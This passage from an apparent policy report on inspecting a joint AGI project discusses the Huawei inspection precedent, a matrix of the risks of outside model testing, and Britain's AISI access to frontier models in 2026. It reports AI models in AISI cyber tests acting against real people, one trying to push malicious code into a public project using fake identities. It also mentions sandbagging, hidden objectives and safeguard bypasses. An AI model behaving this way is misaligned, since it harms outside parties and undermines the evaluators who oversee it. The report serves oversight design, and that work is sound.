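The inspections were still worthwhile. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Inspectors can find real faults without proving that they have seen everything, but they cannot vouch for what they haven't seen. An AI project's weights are easier to match than Huawei's code, because comparing a single hash is enough. The software around the weights could become as disorderly as Huawei's code, so a treaty should require the project to make its whole system reproducible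 before the first inspection.

### What finally excluded Huawei

In January 2020, the British government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the part of the 5G network that connects devices to phone masts, even though the Oversight Board's findings about the trouble with matching code were already public. It excluded the company only from the most sensitive parts of the network.

In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions, restricting Huawei's supply of chips made with American technology, including chips Huawei had designed itself. The NCSC identified two consequences for inspection. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was under sanctions, so Huawei could apparently no longer send it the affected equipment and binaries. Huawei would also have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips or untested tools, and the NCSC thought it would be extremely difficult,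 perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the results.

On 14 July 2020, the UK government announced in *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* that it would ban purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and require the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. It attributed the decision to the sanctions. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, also cites American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong as background. These may have made the ban easier to adopt, but the sanctions explain why the NCSC changed its technical advice within six months.

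Britain solved the first of the two problems fairly quickly. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the centre moved in November 2020 to a new company that was not under sanctions and continued to inspect older equipment. Britain could not solve the second problem, because a legal change could not make the redesigned products easier to understand.

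A government outside the arrangement between Britain and Huawei disrupted it with an export rule. Outer-tier states would be more exposed, since the government most likely to impose such a rule would be a leading member of the project. They should insist that the treaty exempt inspection from export controls and that the inspectors work for a separate legal body from the start. The treaty should also require the project to tell inspectors about major changes to its chips or software early enough for them to examine the new system before the project relies on it.

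## What does access put at risk?

A joint AGI project would have reason to distrust its inspectors too. Scientists who come to check a model could steal it, learn how to build a similar one, or create a security weakness that others could exploit. Companies already give these reasons for limiting outside tests, and a joint project could make a stronger case.

### The case for restricting access

Testers ask to see what a developer most needs to protect. According to Hurel and colleagues, whose RUSI taskforce included people from frontier laboratories, companies worry mainly about leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and interference with their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who fine-tunes a model and studies its filters learns how to get past its safeguards. Even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who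 works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and a company may have few people experienced in it.

Governments cite national security as a reason to restrict access. A US order in June 2026 barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the order as an escalation in Washington's effort to treat the most advanced systems as national security assets.

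For a joint project, secrecy would also be a safety measure, because it protects the monopoly that would let the project slow down. If a careless visitor leaked the model's weights, the project could have a rival almost at once, perhaps one with no safety staff. The project's directors could reasonably argue that one leak would do more harm than a dozen inspections would prevent.

This argument is strong against handing over weights but much weaker against supervised use of a model on the project's own machines. In February 2023, Meta distributed LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as a case of accidental exposure. Their other examples, such as theft by an employee, come from elsewhere in the industry. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

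### Seven risks and a matrix

Hurel and colleagues sort the risks of outside testing into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training another model on the outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model so that it no longer behaves as intended.
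- **Safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without altering the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive information gets out by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone gets hold of a tester's login.
- **Access persistence:** a tester's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

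The access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access would help an attacker. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, not that anyone is likely to attempt it.

| Kind of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Safety bypass | Model theft; weaponisation; credential compromise; access persistence | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure |
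| Reading internals | Model theft; accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction; safety bypass; weaponisation; credential compromise | None |
| Altering internals, including fine-tuning | Model manipulation; safety bypass; weaponisation; access persistence | Model theft; accidental exposure; credential compromise | None |
| Instructions and settings | None | Safety bypass; accidental exposure; credential compromise; access persistence | Model manipulation |
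| Training data | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure | Model manipulation; weaponisation; credential compromise | Safety bypass |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction; safety bypass; credential compromise | Model manipulation; weaponisation |
| Tools and outside connections | Access persistence | Safety bypass | None |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise; access persistence | Model theft; model manipulation; weaponisation; accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction; safety bypass |

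Hurel and colleagues conclude that altering internals is the riskiest kind of access, which is consistent with its four high ratings in the matrix. They consider queries and test results the least risky overall, which is harder to reconcile with the matrix because each has one high rating, while instructions and settings have none.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They draw on three workshops in late 2025 and further consultations, involving 39 people in all. Google supported the project, and developers helped to rate the risks of giving outsiders access. A state should therefore not treat the ratings as neutral measurements, but this is no reason to dismiss the report, which argues for making outside access workable.

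The report also covers only independent evaluators, not government regulators. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access by governments, which claim a right to see and assess a model, from access by independent evaluators, whose purpose is assurance. An outer-tier state's institute would combine the two roles. Its scientists might want only to judge safety, while other parts of their government wanted the technology.

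### Why the most informative tests are often risky

A good test removes whatever keeps the scientist from seeing the model's real abilities, and an attacker wants the same obstacles removed. Fine-tuning restored the full performance of AISI's two sandbagging models, but it can also remove a model's refusals. Training data helped auditors find the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game, but a rival could learn a good deal from similar data about how to build the project's model.

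However, the risk of each kind of access does not closely match its value. Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as high risk for theft and accidental exposure, yet it added the least value on average in the auditing games. The best tools in AuditBench needed only unusual kinds of black-box access, which Hurel and colleagues rate as high risk only for safety bypass.

A treaty can also make a valuable right less risky than the matrix implies. Hurel and colleagues use one row for everything from fine-tuning through an interface to full control over the weights. If nobody else uses the tuned copy and the project deletes it after the test, manipulation and persistent access are much smaller worries, though safety bypass and weaponisation remain possible while the copy exists. A project that cited the four high ratings to refuse such tests would be exaggerating the danger.

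### Risks specific to states

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider why a government might fear joint safety research. It could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They judge joint evaluations to be harder to manage than research on verification or agreement on shared protocols.

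Evaluators look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and developers can use the same methods. Telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A weapons programme could also use a good measure of a dangerous ability to train a model to score well on it.

**Help for a national AI programme.** An outer-tier state may still have its own AI companies and smaller models, and may be considering leaving the treaty. A scientist who learns which training methods worked could save that state's AI programme months of work without stealing any files. The treaty could bar testers from model development for a few years after their last visit. A large country could accept that rule, but a country with five qualified people might have to choose between testing the project's models and having any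 AI industry.

Access could be used for **espionage**, as reportedly happened during UN inspections in Iraq. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the *Washington Post* reported in March 1999 that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed to relay pictures from the inspectors' cameras. The antennas were reportedly meant to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. The inspectors' past and present leaders denied knowing about this.

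If the report was right, an intelligence service can exploit an inspection without the inspectors' help, so the project would have to control scientists' equipment as well as screen them for bad motives. A UN panel recommended employing inspectors directly wherever possible instead of borrowing experts from governments. If the project did the same, an outer-tier state would have to rely on scientists it could not choose or instruct.

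**Dangerous findings.** If a report finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen, a health ministry can use it to decide what to prepare for, but a terrorist group can also use it to decide which model to steal. Charnock and colleagues warn that full test transcripts may contain details about specific pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards. They suggest redaction, non-disclosure agreements and limiting the most hazardous reports to evaluators with strong security. Each of these measures makes it harder for a government to show its public why it does or doesn't trust the project.

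Access also puts the state's own secrets at risk. Bucknall and colleagues note that judging the threat a model poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A realistic test of whether the model could disable a power grid might reveal the grid's weak points. Secure enclaves could hide such tests from the project, but then the project could not check them for signs of misuse.

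### Tests that reached real people

Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave on their own but focus on what people might do. Two months after they published, models under test at AISI caused a security incident with no attacker involved.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

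The activity began on 25 July 2026. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI accepts that its own set-up contributed. Errors in some tasks made them appear impossible to solve within the rules, and nobody had told the models how they could use the internet. But a model also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

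AISI now expects staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Other testers had similar problems that month. OpenAI (2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular accidentally connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases that Anthropic found in its first search of past tests. They also involved an outside evaluation environment. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated AISI's incident, they saw similar results in models from several developers,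 so choosing a different model would not remove the risk.

AISI, one of the most experienced government testers, took up to three days to notice. A new institute with a handful of staff would probably do worse. A project would therefore have good reason to restrict tests that combine internet access with disabled safeguards, or to require that they take place at a supervised site.

Such restrictions would also give the project more control over its examiners. After the incidents, OpenAI announced that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. This could prevent accidents, but a developer that can refuse these requests can also stop a tester from measuring what its model can do.

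### Twenty institutes or one site

Suppose 20 outer-tier states each have an institute with access to the project's models, and each institute has a 2% chance of a security breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A single shared site with equally good security would have a 2% chance. Over five years, the figures rise to 87% and 10%.

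Nobody has measured the 2%, but the experience of METR, which handles unreleased models, provides some evidence. It had two notable security incidents in the spring of 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from a researcher's server and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to deceive its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally left some sensitive model outputs accessible to anyone who found a particular bug, which an outside security researcher was the first to find.

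METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. The incidents could count as two breaches, one or none, depending on the definition, but 2% looks optimistic for an institute with less experience and money.

The risk of a breach would also differ between institutes. If 19 institutes had a 1% chance of a breach and the last had a 15% chance, the chance of at least one breach would be about 30%. Without the weak institute, it would be 17%. A common security standard, with money for states that could not otherwise meet it, might therefore achieve much of the reduction in risk that closing institutes would. Breaches would also not be independent, since one flaw could expose every institute that used the same software or contractor. For a given risk at each institute, this makes a year with at least one breach less likely, but a year with many breaches more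 likely.

The calculation also treats all breaches as equally serious. A thief who breaks into an institute with remote access gets a login that the project can cancel, and perhaps some transcripts. The project cannot take back stolen weights. Suppose a stolen login does one unit of harm and stolen weights do 100. Twenty institutes with logins would then add an expected 0.4 units of harm a year, while 20 with copies of the weights would add 40. The project's own site has to hold the weights whether or not anyone tests them, and its 2% annual chance of a breach already accounts for two units. On these numbers, which are invented but not absurd, remote testing by many states would add modestly to the risk, while distributing the weights would be reckless.

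A single site would not remove the risk from insiders. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Even in one building, scientists from 20 countries would still have ties to 20 governments, and a thief who got in could take everyone's findings at once.

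### What the safeguards cost

Hurel and colleagues propose most of the safeguards below, but they do not set out what each would cost a tester in independence.

| Risk | Proposed safeguard | Cost to the tester's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves; work areas that block exports; session logs; screening of staff | The project can review the work and object to particular scientists, who cannot take all their evidence home |
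| Capability reconstruction | Access limited to a defined task; approval on a need-to-know basis; review of queries | The project decides what scientists need to know, and they cannot easily follow up a surprise |
| Model manipulation | Fine-tuning in a sealed environment | Scientists rely on the project to run the job and to keep the copy until they have finished |
| Safety bypass | Time limits; agreed procedures for disclosing weaknesses | The project influences when the public hears of a weakness |
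| Accidental exposure | Security training; secure handling; notice of incidents | Testers must report their own mistakes to the organisation they are judging |
| Credential compromise | Stronger logins; monitoring; a security assessment before access | A strict assessment could become a way to exclude a state |
| Access persistence | Automatic expiry of logins | Scientists need fresh permission for later checks, which makes surprise checks difficult |
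| Espionage | Inspectors who work for an international body | The state cannot send or instruct its own scientists |
| Help for a national AI programme | A temporary bar on model development by testers | Small states may run out of qualified people |
| Dangerous findings | Redaction; restricted reports; notice to the project within a set number of hours | The state cannot publish its best evidence, and the project has time to prepare a reply |

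Hurel and colleagues' table of safeguards has no entry for model manipulation. But sealed fine-tuning, which they list under safety bypass, would also deal with most of the manipulation risk.

Making the developer alone responsible for every technical control suits a company protecting its property. In a joint project, however, this would let the organisation under examination set the limits on each login and run the environment in which scientists worked. It could obstruct a test without refusing it, by approving access slowly or setting it to expire early.

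Testers may also become cautious without any threat from the developer. METR showed its account of its own security incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. Those changes may have been sensible, but an institute that needed the project's approval for next year's tests would find it hard to refuse bigger changes.

A treaty could instead give the technical controls to a security office that answered to all participating states, including those in the outer tier. The office could keep encrypted logs and open them only when an independent panel saw evidence of misuse. It could screen scientists against published criteria and let states appeal rejections. But the office would need deep access to the project's systems to do this, which would make it another target for thieves. The inner-tier states would also have to trust its staff almost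 as much as their own.

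## What has happened when governments tested another country's models?

Since 2023, Britain has tested American companies' AI models before release, although no treaty or law entitles it to. In September 2026 it did not test one of the year's most capable models, but by December it was publishing results on the next one. This is the closest existing parallel to a state that joins a joint AGI project without the right to train its models. However, the models Britain tested belonged to companies, and it gave up nothing to see them.

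### Access by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak how fast their technology was advancing. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The leading developers have let it test models before release, but only voluntarily. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

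Both sides gained from this, as the developers received free expert testing and British ministers received early warning. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times article from May, describes how AISI's testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They told the company, which tried to fix the problem and reported back. AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

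The AI Security Institute (AISI) had its most exclusive access in April 2026, when it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Six days later, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports that the model improved on earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

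Even then, AISI had no regulatory power, and developers did not tell its researchers how they had trained their models. This level of access is closer to AL1 than to AL2 or AL3 on Charnock and colleagues' scale. AISI could show that Mythos Preview was able to carry out a network attack, because a single success proves it. It was much less able to rule out a hidden objective, because the auditors who found one in Anthropic's game had relied on the training data.

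AISI also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, which limits what the public can learn from it. In a 2026 letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, complains that AISI took almost two months to respond properly to a request for a meeting. An outer-tier government that wanted its institute's findings to reassure the public would need to decide beforehand what obligations the institute had to its own parliament.

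### The American restrictions of June

On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order on AI and security. According to RUSI, it allows the US government to preview certain models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. Developers take part voluntarily and the threshold for including a model is classified, so a foreign government cannot tell in advance which models it will have to wait for.

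Ten days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. The stated reasons were national security and a disputed flaw in the models' safeguards. The company shut off both models for everyone.

The US government relaxed the restrictions for Americans first. After two weeks, it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organisations. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, puts their number at more than 100, citing one unnamed source. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. In July, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, the general-use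 version.

As written, the June directive made no exception for allied governments. But AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, when the incident in its cyber tests began, so any interruption to its work on the model was fairly short. Britain's good relationship with Anthropic could not have protected it from the directive, because the company had no power to waive an export control.

Washington had a practical reason to want access to Mythos before others. In June a US official said that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. A government that learns this will want time to repair its systems before many other people can use the model.

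### The model that Britain did not get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved members of Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. Its announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. Kelly (2026) notes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of a model's pre-release evaluation.

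AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access, but the reason is less certain. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), another Reuters report, attributes the story to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter.

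Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House and the two companies did not comment publicly. The evidence for the request therefore comes from unnamed officials, but they came from both governments and had no obvious reason to invent the same story.

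It is harder to say whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed to the request. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners, which is consistent with the report, but it has not said that it was following instructions.

The evidence for what happened next is weaker. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article published by the Straits Times, repeated the claim, but Reuters had not received a reply from the president's representatives or either company.

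Much better evidence came on 2 December, when UK AISI published findings on evaluation awareness that included tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Britain had clearly regained early access to Anthropic's models. The US government may still have insisted on going first, since American agencies could have finished their tests in time for AISI to start before the release.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) could not have made full use of Mythos 5.1 in September anyway, because it had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. It did not announce until 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluations. An outer-tier state whose institute had a similar accident could lose the most important weeks of testing even if the project kept every promise. To avoid this, the state would need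 an agreement for another institute to take over its testing.

### How people read the September decision

The senior official who spoke to Politico, whom Stan quotes, defended the American request by saying that the developers are American and that the White House had followed the same policy for each new frontier model. On this account, Britain would wait its turn and then test as before. This is consistent with the treatment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model that month, which a British government spokesperson said AISI had tested before its public release. American agencies may have finished with it sooner.

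A place in the queue to test a model is of little use if the developer releases the model before the queue moves, as happened with Mythos 5.1. Whether Britain's delay amounted to a refusal depended on how long American agencies took, and Britain had no say in that.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, who called the episode "just the start of what is to come". McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride also called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

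The return of access by December is slight evidence against the strongest version of this prediction, because McBride's argument was about incentives, and these have not changed. AISI's arrangements also give Washington some reason for caution. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with the institute. Parts of the British security services can therefore learn about the models that AISI examines for safety.

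Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If so, the public, including Americans, lost some of the best available testing of Mythos 5.1. This is the most useful argument an outer-tier state could make to the project, because it appeals to the project's interest in finding its own mistakes. It works only if the state's testers are good enough that excluding them would make the testing worse.

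Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system. Newton-Rex wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Such a law would help with products that a company wants to sell in Britain, but it might not have helped here. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule on what may be sold in Britain would not have applied. British law also could not have overridden an American export order.

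Britain has so far moved cautiously in the direction that Newton-Rex recommends. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as proceeding carefully while calls for regulation grow. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, the day after the *Telegraph*'s report, the AI Security Institute says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An agreement that included the United States could address the problem that a British law could not.

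### What the EU and other governments received

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer than AISI. Anthropic had promised it access to Mythos 5 in June (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). An EU spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). That was three months after selected partners had received it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026) and nine days after Anthropic had released the model's successor.

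| Model | Britain's AISI | The EU's ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, announced in April | Published results within a week | Had not received it by May |
| Mythos 5, released in June | Was running it by 25 July | Began testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September | Did not receive it before launch | Had no access on 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, released in early September | Tested it before public release | Had access by 10 September |

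Both Anthropic and the US government had restricted access to Mythos, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for the delay. OpenAI gave ENISA its newest models sooner, so the agency's experience depended heavily on the developer.

ENISA's purpose was also somewhat different. It is examining how well Mythos 5 detects vulnerabilities, which defenders of European networks need to know. RUSI separates access for defenders from access for evaluators, who want to know whether the model itself is safe. A three-month-old model can still find vulnerabilities in a hospital's software, but it is far less useful to a government that wants to influence a release, because the release has already happened.

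Delayed access can also weaken a country's defences. If a model can find weaknesses in any country's networks, the governments that receive it first can repair their own networks first. A government that receives it later stays exposed for longer, and may not know what the others have learned about its systems.

Canada, India, Japan and Singapore also have AI safety institutes, and South Korea helped found the international network that most of these institutes belong to. None of the five governments had received Mythos Preview for safety testing when AISI published its results in April. Lutnick's directive in June applied to their citizens as it did to everyone outside the United States. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for American organisations, which again excluded the five governments. For the most restricted models, an American ally with its own institute therefore had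 about the same access as a country without one.

Such countries can instead study models whose weights are public. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Scientists can fine-tune these models and examine their internals without anyone's permission, which helps them train staff and develop methods. A state that had practised on Qwen would be better prepared to inspect the project's model, but its results would apply only to the open models.

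### Staff, money and computing power

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million (about $480 million) of government funding, according to The Star. CAISI expected about $10 million for the year. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller than the two figures suggest, but still wide. The US government, which asked to test first, has the smaller specialist institute, although other American agencies can also test models.

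Even a modest institute costs more than many governments might expect. AISI pays staff other than its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000). If 100 people earned half that on average, their salaries alone would total almost $10 million, as much as CAISI's whole budget. Even £145,000 is far below what AI companies offer, and some of AISI's staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars to join.

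At Brundage and colleagues' prices, an institute that spent $10 million a year only on audits could pay for 16 to 33 of their lowest-level company audits, or two or three of the continuous ones. Most outer-tier states would have less than this to spend.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for black-box tests because the developer's servers run the model being tested. But the institute also needs AI investigators to hold the conversations and read the results. AuditBench used 896 audits for each tool. A state that checked its own methods this thoroughly before trusting them would have a large computing bill, probably owed to a company in an inner-tier country.

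Even states with enough money would have trouble hiring, because experienced people are scarce. France, Japan and Canada could each afford an institute, but they would be recruiting from the same small group of specialists as AISI and the companies. If each outer-tier state tried to build its own team, many would have too few people to test anything in 20 working days.

### The international network and its joint tests

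Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create an international network of AI safety institutes. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They first met in San Francisco that November.

The network's early joint exercises focused on how to test models, and used models that were already available. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists led tests of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. A second exercise compared two open models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In a third, in 2025, the institutes practised testing AI agents for cyber risks, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They mainly studied how the choice of test method affects the results, because methods for testing agents were still new.

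The language results illustrate what a wide membership can contribute. A team in Nairobi is more likely than one in London to notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili. However, the exercises did not give any member access to an unreleased model that it could not otherwise have tested.

Sharing results could partly make up for this. Before the network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that institutes exchange some of their findings, so that all would be well informed even if only a few had access. They also saw obstacles. A company might refuse to let one institute test its model if it knew that nine others would read the report. Governments would hesitate to share results that touched on national security, and institutes might keep back their best techniques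 for drawing out a model's abilities, because these could help a rival build stronger systems.

Bilateral agreements avoid some of these difficulties because fewer governments see the results. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and good practice with Australia's institute, and Britain issued a joint statement with Germany in June on understanding AI risks. Neither arrangement gives the partner a right to test a model, so if AISI loses access to models, its partners also lose whatever they were learning through it.

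Adan and colleagues also proposed three classes of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and full access to shared resources. Countries at an early stage of this work would be associates, with some access but no vote. Companies and other organisations could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent seats, which at the time would probably have gone to Britain and the United States.

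This is sensible for a club doing technical work, but it would be a bad template for an AGI treaty. The states with the most developed institutes often have frontier companies or are close allies of states that do. They would both direct the project and set its tests. The outer-tier states have the stronger claim to a majority on the body that decides how to test, because they have promised not to build what it tests.

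### National institutes or one inspectorate

The shortage of specialists is the best reason for outer-tier states to pool their testing. If 20 states each contributed 15 people, their joint inspectorate would have 300, about as many inspectors as the International Atomic Energy Agency has and three times the size of AISI. A team of 15 working alone would struggle to cover biology, hacking, interpretability and security. A shared body could also send its findings to all members on the same day, and the project would have only one set of testers to screen.

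The usual argument for many institutes is that one may catch what another misses, but this depends on how independently they work. Suppose an institute has a 40% chance of finding a particular flaw. If three institutes work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If all three use the same methods and have the same blind spots, the chance stays near 40%, and when they all miss the flaw, their agreement creates false confidence.

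National teams are not automatically independent in this sense. AISI publishes its testing toolkit and in June 2026 released more of the software behind its evaluations. This greatly helps a new institute that could not write the software itself. But if 20 countries run AISI's tests, their agreement is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. An inspectorate could get more independence by funding two or three rival teams inside one organisation and forbidding them to confer until each had reported.

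A shared inspectorate would also be a single target for political pressure. In September 2026, a reported request to two companies was apparently enough to keep one institute from getting access to a new model. The same request about a shared inspectorate would shut out every outer-tier state at once. It would also offend 20 governments instead of one, which might provide some protection. The amount of protection would depend on whether those governments were willing to act together, and they might be reluctant if some hoped to join the inner tier.

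On balance, a shared inspectorate is the better choice for inspecting the project's site and records, which takes security clearance, long experience and a good deal of money. National institutes should keep the right to run remote tests because they know their own languages and infrastructure, and a government may not want to describe its power grid to an international body. Adan and colleagues mention regional institutes as a middle option, which might suit countries that could supply only one or two specialists.

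### Where the parallel breaks down

A treaty would give an outer-tier state a right that Britain never had. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, it broke no agreement that Britain could enforce. If a joint project withheld a model, it would violate its founding terms, and other members would have to decide whether to defend the project.

In other ways Britain was better placed than an outer-tier state would be. It could deal with several developers, so AISI was testing OpenAI's new model during the weeks when it lacked access to Anthropic's. If the project had a monopoly, a state that lost access would have no other frontier model to test. Companies also compete for customers and reputation, which gives them some reason to welcome a respected outside tester. A project without rivals would have less to gain from AISI's approval.

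Britain also remained free to build its own models. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans in June for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. An outer-tier state would have given up that option. The treaty could give such a state bargaining power by suspending its promise not to train whenever the project cut off its access. But few states could start training quickly, and those that did would restart the race that the project was meant to prevent. A threat to train would be most credible from a group of mid-sized economies that had kept their engineers and chips together.

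Britain probably received better treatment in 2026 than most outer-tier states should expect. It is one of America's closest intelligence partners, the Forethought draft would make it a founding member of the project, and Britain's institute is among the best funded in the world. If Washington was willing to make even Britain wait behind the United States, Brazil or Kenya could hardly rely on goodwill.

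The United States would also have far more control over a joint project than it had over Anthropic, which it reportedly had to ask rather than order in September. Under the Forethought draft, it would hold a majority of the votes and host half the data centres, so it could delay outside testing from within the project. To prevent this, a treaty would have to bind the governments that direct the project's managers as well as the managers themselves, and forbid any member to delay another's tests through export controls or informal requests.

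The treaty would still have to deal with Washington's wish to secure its own systems first. One compromise would be to give American agencies a fixed head start. If they had ten working days and the other states then had 20, testing would take six weeks, and the project could not use the model until then. Managers who were replacing their internal models every few weeks would find this hard to accept, and they would try to shorten the other states' 20 days first. It would be safer for every state to begin testing on the same day, and for the project to give them all the same warning about weaknesses the model had found in widely used software.

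## When would outside findings change the project's decisions?

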